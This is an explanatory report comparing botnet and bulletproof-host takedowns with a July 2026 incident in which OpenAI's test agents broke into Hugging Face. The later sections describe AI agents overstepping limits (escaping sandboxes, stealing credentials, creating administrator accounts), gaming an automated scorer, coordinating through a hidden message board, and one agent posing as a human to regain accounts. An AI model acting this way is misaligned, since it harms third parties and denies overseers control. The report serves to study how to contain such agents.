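Spammers who rented botnets didn't have to wait for the owners to regain control. Stewart told Computerworld that customers of Srizbi and Rustock had apparently moved to other botnets. Xarvester, which had been small, now had at least 130,000 bots and was sending some of the same kinds of messages as Srizbi and Rustock had. Cutwail, which had lost little or nothing at McColo, was also very active. Spam could therefore recover even if a botnet's owners never regained control of it.

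### The computers that stayed infected

All three botnets could return because their bots were still installed and trying to connect. The owners took days or weeks to find a new control server. Without the installed bots, they would have had to infect hundreds of thousands of computers again.

A botnet without a control server loses value over time, because people clean or replace their computers and the owner can't easily make up the losses. Stewart said the owners had to decide whether it was "worth it to regain control or just build a new botnet". Each week the bots stayed disconnected made building a new one more attractive, so FireEye's purchases may have done lasting damage to Srizbi even though its owners eventually reconnected.

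Infected computers were also easier to find in the weeks after the disconnection. A bot that has lost its server keeps looking for one, and FireEye could record the address of each computer that tried. Once a bot reconnects, it stops searching and becomes much harder to spot. By 26 November FireEye had identified more than 100,000 users with Srizbi on their computers and was working with Microsoft, VeriSign and the domain registrar Network Solutions on ways to reach them, but the botnet's owners were already reclaiming bots.

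iTnews' *Spam levels to rise as Srizbi botnet returns* quotes FireEye as expecting people to ask how the largest botnet in the world could update itself when a security firm had "near complete control over it". Some Slashdot readers wanted somebody to order the bots to shut down and warn the computers' users. Others objected that this would mean breaking into people's computers a second time. Stone-Gross and colleagues, who controlled a botnet for ten days, decided against even sending it an empty list of target websites, because they couldn't predict the effect on a critical machine such as a hospital server. They passed what they learned about the victims to internet providers and the police instead.

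Microsoft was better placed to clean the computers, but its removal tool didn't cover Srizbi until three months after carriers disconnected McColo. Stern reports that the tool then removed nearly all the infections within weeks, and that Elphisoft seems not to have tried to recover the rest.

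## Later takedowns that added domain seizures, court orders and sanctions

Seven months after carriers cut off McColo, an American court ordered carriers to cut off another Californian host, Pricewert, which traded as 3FN. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair business practices, had asked for the order. It accused 3FN of recruiting criminals as customers and helping them run botnets.

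### A court order against 3FN

According to the FTC, the temporary restraining order of June 2009 required 3FN's upstream providers and data centres to stop serving it, and froze its assets. Unlike the campaign against Atrivo, the order covered all of the host's suppliers at once, and the freeze must have made it hard for 3FN to pay new ones.

The FTC also had evidence that 3FN knew what its customers were doing, which officials had found hard to prove about McColo. It filed transcripts of instant messages in which senior 3FN employees and botnet owners discussed how to configure the owners' botnets. Some of this evidence came from McColo. Associated Press' *FTC shuts allegedly rogue Internet provider* (2009) reports that NASA investigators traced intrusions into the agency's computers to McColo's servers. A search warrant then revealed that the same servers had been routing conversations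 between 3FN's staff and customers. At least some of the evidence from McColo therefore reached a court, although Hinckley had feared that the carriers had spoiled any prosecution by disconnecting the company.

Unlike Atrivo and McColo, 3FN could answer the charges before a judge, but only after it had gone offline. It went down on about 4 June, and the court set the hearing for 15 June. In May 2010 the FTC (2010) announced that a judge had shut the company down permanently. The company had to hand over $1.08 million, and a receiver would sell its servers.

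The order closed 3FN for good but had much less effect on spam, and companies disagreed about how much. Google saw spam fall by 30 per cent at once, then climb 14 per cent by the end of the month, according to a blog post quoted by CircleID (2009). Marshal8e6 recorded a 15 per cent fall and a return to normal within about a week, according to SC Media's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam*. MessageLabs found that spam made up 90.4 per cent of email in June, the same as before, according to Packet Storm. Spamhaus (2009) saw hardly any change in the total reaching its spam traps.

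Google later wrote that spam had rebounded "in less than a month" after the 3FN shutdown. That is hard to reconcile with SC Media's *Spam increased in Q2 despite 3FN takedown*, in which a Google manager said four weeks after the shutdown that spam had made up about half of its decline. Even the slower recovery was much faster than the four months spammers needed after McColo.

Most of the drop came from a single botnet, Cutwail, whereas McColo had hosted the control servers of five or six of the largest botnets. Cutwail's owners were also better prepared. MessageLabs found that the botnet was back to a third of its former output within hours, and its analyst thought spammers had learned from McColo to keep backups. Spamhaus measured a smaller recovery. By 9 June, one variant of Cutwail had returned to about a quarter of its old volume, apparently through new control servers at other providers,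 while another had never completely stopped but wasn't recovering.

On 1 August 2009 the Latvian host Real Host, where a blog had found some of the Russian Business Network's old domains, went offline too. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reports that spam fell by 38 per cent and returned to normal within a few days. Researchers believed that Real Host had also housed control servers for the Cutwail botnet, so Cutwail's owners had probably lost a host twice in two months and recovered both times. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that the second recovery took two days. It describes "diminishing returns" from taking down hosts and says that opponents of spam had therefore turned to attacking the botnets themselves.

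### FireEye attacks Mega-D's servers and domain names together

Mega-D had recovered faster than most of the botnets at McColo because its bots looked up their control servers by domain name. FireEye had also learned from its attempt to buy Srizbi's names that blocking one route back was not enough. According to hpHosts' *Smashing Mega-D/Ozdok botnet in 24 hours* (2009), a repost of FireEye's own announcement, the company planned to attack every fallback so fast that the owners would have no time to react. Computerworld's *Good Guys Bring Down Mega-D Botnet* describes most of the steps:

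1. FireEye assembled recordings of Mega-D's network traffic and samples of its software, as evidence for the companies whose help it needed.
2. It contacted the internet providers that hosted the control servers. The American providers, which had most of them, shut them down. Providers in Turkey and Israel didn't.
3. Domain registrars pointed the names that Mega-D was using to nowhere. The Turkish and Israeli servers stayed online, but the bots could no longer find them.
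4. The bots also had a list of spare names that their owners planned to register in an emergency. FireEye and the registrars claimed those first and pointed them to sinkholes, servers that record which computers connect but give them no orders.
5. As a last resort, the bots computed a new name each day from the date. FireEye registered some of these in advance.

The third step was the main improvement on what the carriers did to McColo, because a host that refused to help no longer mattered much once the bots had no domain name that led to it. The fifth step was the weak point, as it had been with Srizbi. Miller points out in *Mega-D Botnet*, a set of course notes from Georgetown University, that nobody could keep registering a domain name every day. He also notes that four locations with control servers were still online.

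The sinkholes recorded 264,784 addresses in one day, from which FireEye estimated that about 250,000 computers were infected. Over five days the count rose to 487,430, mostly because many computers changed address.

The first results were excellent. Mega-D had sent 11.8 per cent of the spam that MessageLabs saw on 1 November, and three days later it sent less than 0.1 per cent. Nisbet (2009), in *Mega-D (aka Ozdok) crippled*, reported that MessageLabs normally saw between 600 and 1,600 of the botnet's addresses a day and now saw fewer than 50. He expected that it would take a long time to regain its former standing, if it ever did. (Accounts date the attack anywhere from 4 to 6 November, perhaps because FireEye's work took several days.)

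People who received spam would hardly have noticed the takedown. In *FireEye's Ozdok Botnet Takedown In Spam Blocklists and Volume*, Quarterman and Whinston counted messages that reached a set of spam traps. Messages from Mega-D fell by more than 99 per cent, from 3.5 million to 8,600. But total spam from the ten North American networks that sent the most dipped only slightly on 7 November and immediately rose again. It had dipped further on 2 November, before FireEye acted, which the researchers couldn't explain. Spam from one of Comcast's networks then rose quickly, and they wondered whether removing Mega-D had let a more prolific botnet take its place.

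### Mega-D returns in sixteen days

Cho, Caballero and three colleagues at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were already monitoring Mega-D when FireEye attacked it. They had written programs that imitated bots without sending spam, and used them to collect message templates from the botnet's servers. Their paper, *Insights from the Inside*, reports that a template server survived the takedown, but nobody changed its templates for a week. On 13 November the templates began directing bots to a new server. Sixteen days after the takedown, Mega-D was sending more spam than before.

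They inferred from the idle week that the owners had no spare hosting and needed that long to set some up. They thought the owners might have recovered their bots by redirecting them from the surviving servers, but might equally have infected new computers, because Mega-D was known to spread through paid services that installed other people's malicious software. These services charged as little as $6 per thousand computers.

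At that price, 250,000 new bots would cost $1,500, about what FireEye spent on domain names to block Srizbi for two weeks. Some installations would fail or be found, so the real cost was probably higher, but still tiny for a business like this. Cutting bots off from their owner does lasting damage only if they are expensive to replace, and by late 2009 they no longer were.

Mega-D also allows a fairer comparison than most, because it lost its control servers twice. After McColo's carriers withdrew in 2008, the botnet needed three or four weeks to return to full strength. In 2009 FireEye attacked its hosts, active domain names and spare domain names together, and it recovered in just over two weeks. The combined attack worked no better than the disconnection, and seems to have worked slightly worse, probably because the botnet's owners had become quicker at rebuilding.

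One of the botnet's alleged owners was in the United States when FireEye acted against it. Krebs on Security (2010) reports that Oleg Nikolaenko, a 23-year-old from Moscow, had arrived on 29 October and visited Las Vegas. He flew home on 9 November, two days earlier than planned, and the new server appeared in the templates four days later. An FBI agent wrote in the complaint against him that he had probably left to repair the botnet. Hinckley had wanted arrests on the same day as a disconnection. Nikolaenko's visit would have been an unusually good opportunity to make one, though the investigators may not yet have known who he was.

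A convicted seller of counterfeit watches and pills told investigators about an affiliate called "Docent", and they identified Nikolaenko because Docent's commissions went to an online payment account in his name. The police arrested him in November 2010 when he came back to Las Vegas for a car show, and he pleaded not guilty.

By then Mega-D was already nearly inactive. *FBI arrests man for Mega-D botnet*, published by iTnews, reports that the botnet's share of all spam had reached 20 per cent earlier in 2010, then declined for months until it sent none. Nobody has established why. Nikolaenko had apparently kept earning money from spam in other ways, and Spamit, which paid him to advertise pharmacies, closed in September, so spamming in general may have become less attractive.

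### Microsoft seizes Rustock's servers

Microsoft also went after botnets' domain names and servers by suing the botnets' owners. In February 2010 it obtained restraining orders on more than 250 domain names that controlled the Waledac botnet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft and US feds shut down giant spamming operation*. Suspending domain names would have done little against the Rustock botnet, because in 2008 most of its bots had their servers' numerical addresses built in.

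By 2010 Rustock was by far the largest source of spam, sending 47.5 per cent of the world's total at its peak, according to Symantec figures in iTnews' *Microsoft details Rustock botnet takedown*. Microsoft sued Rustock's unknown operators as "John Doe" in Seattle, arguing that they had harmed the company and the public. The drug company Pfizer and the American and Dutch authorities also took part in the takedown.

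The judge allowed Microsoft to seize hard drives and reroute internet addresses. On 16 March 2011, several weeks after the ruling, two US marshals, two forensics experts and a Microsoft lawyer arrived unannounced at Wholesale Internet, a hosting company in Kansas City. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that anyone who tried to interfere risked arrest. In all, the marshals and Microsoft took servers from five hosting companies in seven American cities. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) says that upstream providers helped cut off the addresses the bots used.

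That last measure closed the gap that Rustock's owners had used in 2008, when Telia briefly reconnected McColo. Finding another careless carrier in 2011 would not have helped them, because the machines were in evidence rooms and the addresses no longer led to them. Rustock's owners had spread their servers since McColo, so no single carrier could have taken them all offline. This might have protected them against a public campaign like the one against Atrivo, which would have given them time to move. Threatpost's *Rustock* singles out the lack of warning as the takedown's notable success.

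Observers saw Rustock's spam drop sharply on 17 March. Microsoft counted 1,601,619 internet addresses of infected computers in March and 702,860 in June, a fall of 56 per cent, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft chops Rustock botnet in half*. The number fell by 69 per cent in India, which had the most infections. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* (2011) reports that Microsoft considered the botnet effectively crippled in July, nearly four months after the seizure.

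The remaining 700,000 addresses suggest that Rustock's owners still had plenty of infected computers in June, if they could have reached them. Srizbi had sent a large part of the world's spam with only about a quarter of a million bots. Cleaning therefore can't be the main reason Rustock stayed quiet in the first months. It is less clear why its owners didn't buy new installations, as Mega-D's owners may have done. Perhaps they feared what investigators would find on the seized drives, a deterrent that neither a carrier nor a registrar can impose.

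### What made a takedown last

| Takedown | Means | First effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Carriers withdrew | All spam down about 70% (Google) | About four months |
| 3FN, June 2009 | Court order to carriers and data centres, assets frozen | All spam down 15% (Marshal8e6) or 30% (Google) | About a week, or a month or more |
| Real Host, August 2009 | Host went offline | All spam down 38% (MessageLabs) | Two days to a few days |
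| Mega-D, November 2009 | Hosts, live names and spare names attacked together | Mega-D's spam down more than 99%, total almost unchanged | 16 days |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Court order, servers seized, addresses cut off | Sharp fall in Rustock's spam | Still crippled after nearly four months |

The number of measures explains little of this. McColo's carriers used only one, yet the effect on the world's spam lasted far longer than after the 3FN takedown, which involved a court, a regulator and an asset freeze. More botnets depended on McColo, and their owners weren't ready. Surprise became less effective as botnet owners learned to keep spare servers. By the end of 2009, MessageLabs thought they could recover in hours rather than the weeks or months they had once needed, according to Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report*. Microsoft still caused a long interruption for owners who had learned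 this, by combining secrecy with physical seizure.

John Bambenek, who had argued in 2008 that researchers should shut down criminal hosts instead of studying them, later compared several takedowns in a conference talk, *Takedowns*. He rates the campaign against the Conficker worm a success. Companies and police in many countries worked together, and the worm's owners lost control of it, although some 600,000 computers were still infected. As with Rustock, the defenders could keep the owners out without first cleaning every machine.

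Bambenek's example of failure is another Microsoft operation, against No-IP, a company that keeps domain names pointed at computers whose addresses change. Microsoft wanted to stop a small percentage of the names, but it took over No-IP's system without being able to run it, and many other customers lost service. Bambenek faults Microsoft for not cooperating with anyone outside the company and for apparently not assessing the risk to bystanders. Microsoft settled with No-IP privately. The takeover did more damage than Atrivo's carriers could have done by cutting off one host with a bad reputation, and it harmed customers of a provider that was not a criminal operation.

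### Sanctions on bulletproof hosts

Spam botnets could keep operating after losing a host, but in 2025 several governments tried to make it harder for hosts to stay in business. On 1 July, the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* (2025) announced sanctions against Aeza Group, a Russian company that rented servers to ransomware gangs, data thieves and drug sellers. The sanctions also covered two affiliated companies and four people.

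The sanctions froze Aeza's assets in the United States and prohibited Americans from doing business with it, as Silent Push, a company that tracks criminal infrastructure, explains. An American carrier therefore can't sell Aeza transit, even if it believes Aeza's promises to reform. American data centres can't rent it space, registrars can't sell it domain names and banks can't process its payments. One designation covers every kind of supplier that a botnet or its host depends on, so nobody has to persuade them individually.

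Sanctions apply directly only to people and companies within the jurisdiction of the country that imposes them. A Russian carrier can keep selling to Aeza and exchange traffic with foreign networks. A ban on dealing with a company also doesn't obviously require carriers to discard packets that reach them through an intermediary. In 2008, after refusing Atrivo, Global Crossing still carried Esthost's traffic, which reached it through three intermediaries.

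Aeza responded by moving its infrastructure to another autonomous system, and Silent Push noticed the move as it happened. In November, twenty weeks after the sanctions on Aeza, the United States and its partners listed a company called Hypercore as a front for Aeza, according to *US, UK & Australia sanction Russian host over ransomware links* (Salmon, 2025).

They did so as part of a larger action against Media Land, another Russian host. Reuters' *US, UK, Australia announce sanctions against Russia-based Media Land over ransomware operations* (2025) dates the announcement to 19 November (20 November in Australia). The three governments blocked the company's assets in their countries and barred their citizens and businesses from dealing with it. Banks that broke the rules risked sanctions themselves, so they have some reason to refuse Media Land's money even if a customer presents it under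 another name.

The Australian Federal Police (2025) reported that the two men behind Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud had served cybercriminals for ten years. Little public evidence shows what their customers did after the sanctions. Since Media Land's servers and staff were largely out of reach in Russia, the sanctions may have deprived it of foreign suppliers and payments without taking much of it offline.

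### Stark Industries moves before the sanctions arrive

The evidence is much better for Stark Industries Solutions, a host that appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and soon became a major source of attacks on European websites. In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned the company and two brothers who ran it, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, freezing their assets and barring the brothers from entering the EU. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* points out that the EU's decision mentioned Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, several times but didn't sanction it.

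The brothers also had twelve days' warning. webhosting.today (2026) gives most of the sequence:

- On 8 May, the Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe reported that the brothers would be on the next sanctions list.
- By 16 May, Stark's autonomous system, AS44477, belonged to PQ Hosting Plus, a new company in Moldova.
- On 20 May, the EU announced the sanctions. By then Stark's Russian infrastructure had gone to UFO Hosting in Moscow, according to GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game*.
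- On 29 May, PQ.Hosting publicly changed its name to THE.Hosting and transferred its business to WorkTitans, a Dutch company founded in 2019.
- On 24 June, by the date that Krebs on Security (2025) gives, THE.Hosting was under WorkTitans' control, with a different autonomous system, AS209847.

An asset freeze ought to make this kind of transfer difficult, because address blocks are worth money and the European registry, RIPE, is based in the Netherlands and has to follow EU law. But a freeze can only stop a sanctioned company from moving what it still owns. Stark's network number changed hands four days before the sanctions took effect, so RIPE had no sanctions-related reason to refuse the transfer.

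The Russian Business Network had done much the same in 2007, when it obtained new addresses from RIPE under Chinese company names. Stark's successors were easier to recognise. PQ Hosting Plus used the same telephone number as the original PQ Hosting. Recorded Future (2025) also found that the registry entries of PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans were linked to one email address, which it attributed to Dmitrii Miasnikov, a Russian network operator. A carrier that checked new customers against such records could have spotted the connection, but checking their names against a list would not have been enough.

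Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) traced WorkTitans to Youssef Zinad, whose personal websites were all hosted by the Dutch company MIRhosting. daily.dev's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* reports that investigators later found WorkTitans and MIRhosting were the networks pro-Russian attackers used most against Danish government bodies during the 2025 municipal elections. Months after the sanctions, the kind of attacks the EU had meant to stop were still coming from the companies accused of taking over Stark's business.

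GreyNoise's 2025 conclusion that the reshuffle had made months of regulatory work largely pointless now looks too harsh. On 18 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the EU acted, the Dutch financial crime agency FIOD arrested Zinad and Andrey Nesterenko, his co-owner in the two hosting companies, and seized more than 800 servers. It accuses them of breaking sanctions law by providing infrastructure to Stark. Daily Security Review's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Stark Industries Servers, Arrests Two* notes that the breach of sanctions was itself the offence. Prosecutors had doubted that they could convince a jury that McColo took part in its customers' crimes. Dutch prosecutors can concentrate on whom the two men were supplying, although they must still show that WorkTitans was in effect serving Stark.

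The seizure is by far the largest measured loss in the Stark case, and it took a year because officials first had to establish who was behind the new names. It covered only machines in the Netherlands. FIOD could not reach the infrastructure that Stark had transferred to UFO Hosting in Moscow before the sanctions.

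## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and who cut the agents off

McColo and Stark Industries made money from customers who broke the law. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using machines that belonged to ordinary businesses. These businesses, unlike the two hosts, had no reason to protect the agents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running the agents as part of a test.

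The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. The company also switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

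Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board inside a shared service that supplied all of them with software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

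Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face thought the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

The attack went through these stages, in UTC:

1. On 8 July, agents reached the public internet.
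2. On 9 July, they began running code in a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. They used it as their base outside OpenAI.
3. On 10 July, they found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online.
4. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, they got the first internal data from a Hugging Face server. They ran their first command there that afternoon, and had administrator access to several groups of machines within 13 hours.
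5. On Monday 13 July, Hugging Face locked them out. The last action in its reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, took place at 14:14.

The agents took credentials and private source code. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared connected to the test.

### Who could have stopped them

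Unlike a botnet's infected computers, the agents all ran in one place, at OpenAI. Outside OpenAI, they mostly had equipment for passing on instructions. On Hugging Face's servers, they left a small program that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Without the agents, the program would have kept checking without receiving new commands, much as Srizbi's bots did after McColo went offline.

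| Company | What it could cut off | What it knew | When it acted | What its action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents themselves | From 27 June, that agents were misusing its systems; from 20 July, that they had probably attacked Hugging Face | Rebuilt the package service on 5–6 July; began stopping the test runs on 19 July | The rebuild delayed the agents by about two days; ending the runs stopped them, six days after the attack |
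| Modal | The rented sandbox | Nothing before 13 July, as far as anyone has reported | Hugging Face contacted it on 13 July; the time of any shutdown isn't public | The agents' main base outside OpenAI |
| Public relay and storage services | Single accounts, pages and connections | Apparently nothing | No known action during the attack | Nothing during the attack |
| Hugging Face | Its own credentials and machines | That an AI agent system had broken in, but not whose | 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face |

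### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI was the only company that could stop every agent, and it had the earliest warnings. In May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and some internet access that the rules didn't allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

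The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to the service and took it offline. OpenAI started a clean replacement on 6 July, without the old message board and with tighter restrictions, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

OpenAI repaired the service but then let the same kind of agents back onto it, and by the evening of 8 July they had set up a new message board on the replacement. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The responders of 27 June had already described it.

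The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the runs came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began shutting them down at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's own stores and created a new administrator account.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. Another alert also might not have helped, since OpenAI had decided not to act on the one in June.

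### Modal and the relay services

The sandbox at Modal ran an application that a customer had built to compile and run code submitted by anyone on the internet. Modal says the agents stayed inside that customer's container and that its platform was not compromised. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief saying the same. OpenAI also reports that the agents didn't break into Modal itself, but says they gained full control of the customer's container.

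Modal would have had trouble noticing this without help. To spot unusual behaviour, a carrier or hosting company needs some idea of what a customer normally does. This customer's application was built to run strangers' programs, so its normal activity looked much like the attack.

Once Modal knew, it could close one sandbox and leave every other customer online, whereas McColo's carriers had to disconnect a whole company. Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents locked out of the sandbox. In its statement, Modal doesn't say when the sandbox was closed or whether Modal or its customer closed it.

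Closing the sandbox a day earlier would have prevented some of the damage. Late on 12 July, agents connected the sandbox to Hugging Face's internal network, and less than two hours later they were downloading source code through that connection. But closing the sandbox probably wouldn't have ended the attack, because the agents had reached the internet by another route before they found it and could still have used that route. They preferred the sandbox because it was more convenient and because Hugging Face blocked some of the requests that came directly from OpenAI.

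The agents also had many other services available to them. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services. The agents used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also passed requests and results through public websites, including a service for testing web requests, one that takes screenshots of web pages, and several for sharing pasted text.

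Each of these services saw only a small part of the agents' activity, and there is no sign that any recognised what was happening. The storage account belonged to a user of a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents used it from 9 to 13 July, and their files were still publicly accessible when OpenAI began arranging to have them removed on 19 or 20 July.

Hugging Face describes the agents' control channel as "self-migrating", meaning that it moved from one public service to another. FireEye could work out Srizbi's domain names in advance, but nobody could have listed every website that might relay a message for these agents. Asking the relay services one by one to refuse the agents would have been even less promising than buying Srizbi's names.

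### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think some outside process killed the agents, because the agents had started in different batches and their messages didn't mention a budget about to run out. OpenAI's timeline has no entry for that hour.

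Whatever stopped them was almost certainly not an attempt to contain the attack, because OpenAI says nobody there connected its agents with Hugging Face until eight days later. Still, the number of attackers fell more then than at any other point before OpenAI shut the runs down.

The intrusion continued without them. That afternoon the remaining agents collected credentials from Hugging Face's machines in four cloud regions. They also connected to the internal network and copied source code after the mass stop, and by 13 July another agent had become an important coordinator. The remaining agents could continue because the stolen keys and the instructions for using them were on the message board, where any agent could read them. Stopping most of the agents therefore left Hugging Face in nearly as much danger as before.

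Hugging Face ended the attack itself. It closed the way in, cancelled the stolen credentials, removed the agents' programs and rebuilt the affected machines. Transcripts from 13 July show agents finding that their access no longer worked. One received an error message, attributed it to maintenance or heavy traffic, and waited for the service to recover. Another posted on the message board that its key was invalid and that it could not continue its line of work.

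This was a weaker test of a lockout than it appears, because Hugging Face faced only the remainder of the original group. Wijk and colleagues also found that interest in the attack had fallen because the access hadn't produced anything useful about the scoring. Nobody knows whether all 700 agents, with their coordinators and a reason to persist, would have found another way in.

The lockout came more than 57 hours after the first internal data left Hugging Face's servers, and most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests its response that weekend was slower than it wanted.

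Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and agents went on attacking OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July. That day, in a separate test run, agents based on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Ending a run stops its agents, but later agents can still use anything they stored elsewhere.

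### Why nobody identified the agents until 20 July

Hugging Face knew early on that it was dealing with AI agents, because it had a log of more than 17,000 actions carried out at machine speed. But when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model the agents used. It thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into helping, or might be running an open-weight model, which anybody can download. It reported the attack to the police.

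The network addresses were of limited help. Tracing a botnet's orders had usually led investigators to a server that the criminals were renting, but much of this attack came from the sandbox at Modal, which belonged to one of the cloud company's customers, who had been careless and was also a victim.

Some of the evidence did point to OpenAI. On 10 July, Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents' requests because they came from an OpenAI server and looked automated. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of OpenAI's package server, although it isn't clear when anyone noticed it. Seeing the name by 16 July wouldn't have proved that OpenAI was the source, because an attacker could have passed traffic through OpenAI's equipment, just as these agents did through Modal's customer.

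Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from AI companies. Its investigators first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters rejected the attack commands it contained. The filters were meant to hinder attackers, but they couldn't distinguish them from people investigating an attack. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. OpenAI had turned off such filters for the agents in its test.

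OpenAI had evidence that Hugging Face lacked. It knew that agents in a hacking test had broken into one of OpenAI's own services earlier that month. Hugging Face then disclosed an attack by a large group of AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It doesn't seem to have considered that the agents might be its own.

The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents almost by accident. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI searched the files that its agents had stored with Organization 1 and found Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised what had happened.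 Hugging Face had also found the storage account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

The delay after 16 July did Hugging Face no further harm, because the agents had already lost their access. It did harm OpenAI, which would probably have avoided the 19 July break-in if it had recognised its agents in the disclosure and stopped them on 16 July.

### Where the model weights were

An agent can run only where there is a copy of its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any copy leaving the company. Neither do Wijk and colleagues, though they did not examine the full extent of the security breach. OpenAI does report that its agents sent a signing key for the package service to an outside site.

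According to the published evidence, every copy of the agents stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could have stopped them all at any time without help from Modal, Hugging Face or a court. An explicit statement from OpenAI that no copy ran elsewhere would be useful, given how many secrets the agents had read by 19 July.

No single company was ever in that position with a botnet, because the bot software stayed on other people's computers after a disconnection. Agents running on copied weights would be closer to botnets, since the developer could no longer switch them off.

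Even on its own machines, OpenAI needed several attempts to shut down everything related to the research model:

- On 19 July it began stopping the ExploitGym runs, and by the next day nobody could start a new one.
- By 23 July it believed that it had shut down all work involving the same family of research models, and had locked away their weights.
- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack, and of others derived from it.
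- On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which it had missed because few people were using it.

It had therefore taken OpenAI ten days to find and stop every version it has reported, with full access to its own records and no one trying to hide anything from it. (The agents had been interested in tampering with their transcripts, but apparently to deceive the automatic scorer and not the staff.)

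A case at the Chinese company Alibaba was simpler. An agent it was training reportedly mined cryptocurrency without being told to, and alerts from the company's cloud security system reportedly exposed it. Alibaba both trained the agent and ran the cloud, so if the reports are right, it could stop the training without persuading a carrier or working out whose agent it was. OpenAI was in much the same position on 27 June. Its own monitoring had raised an alert and it could have ended the agent's run, but its staff let the run continue.

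## What refusing service would take away from a rogue AI agent

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they apparently all ran on its own computers. If an agent's model ran elsewhere, somebody else would have to act, and who that is depends on whose machines the model runs on.

### Whose machines the model runs on

An agent consists of a model and a much smaller program, called the harness, that carries out the model's instructions on a computer and sends back the results. The two can run on different machines.

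Many agents use a model that its developer serves over the internet. The harness contacts the developer's computers at every step, so the developer can stop the agent by closing its account. A cloud company that resells access to the model can do the same. The harness stays in place but receives no more instructions to carry out. This arrangement most resembles McColo, because one place serves every copy. The developer is also in a stronger position than McColo's carriers were, because nobody else can supply the same model without the developer's permission. McColo briefly got a connection from another carrier four days after its own carriers cut it off.

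The developer does have to recognise the agent among its customers, and an agent that loses one account may get another. Stopping agents is much easier for an organisation that runs them itself. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its tests had taken harmful action against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI contained them within about an hour. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could only suspend the agents' accounts there, and one agent then posed as a human and appealed to get them back, according to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet*.

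An agent might also set up a different model elsewhere before its developer cuts it off. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had Claude and GPT models attempt this in a laboratory. These models couldn't copy their own weights, which stayed with their developers, so they installed a published model on another machine. Closing the original account would not have affected the installed model.

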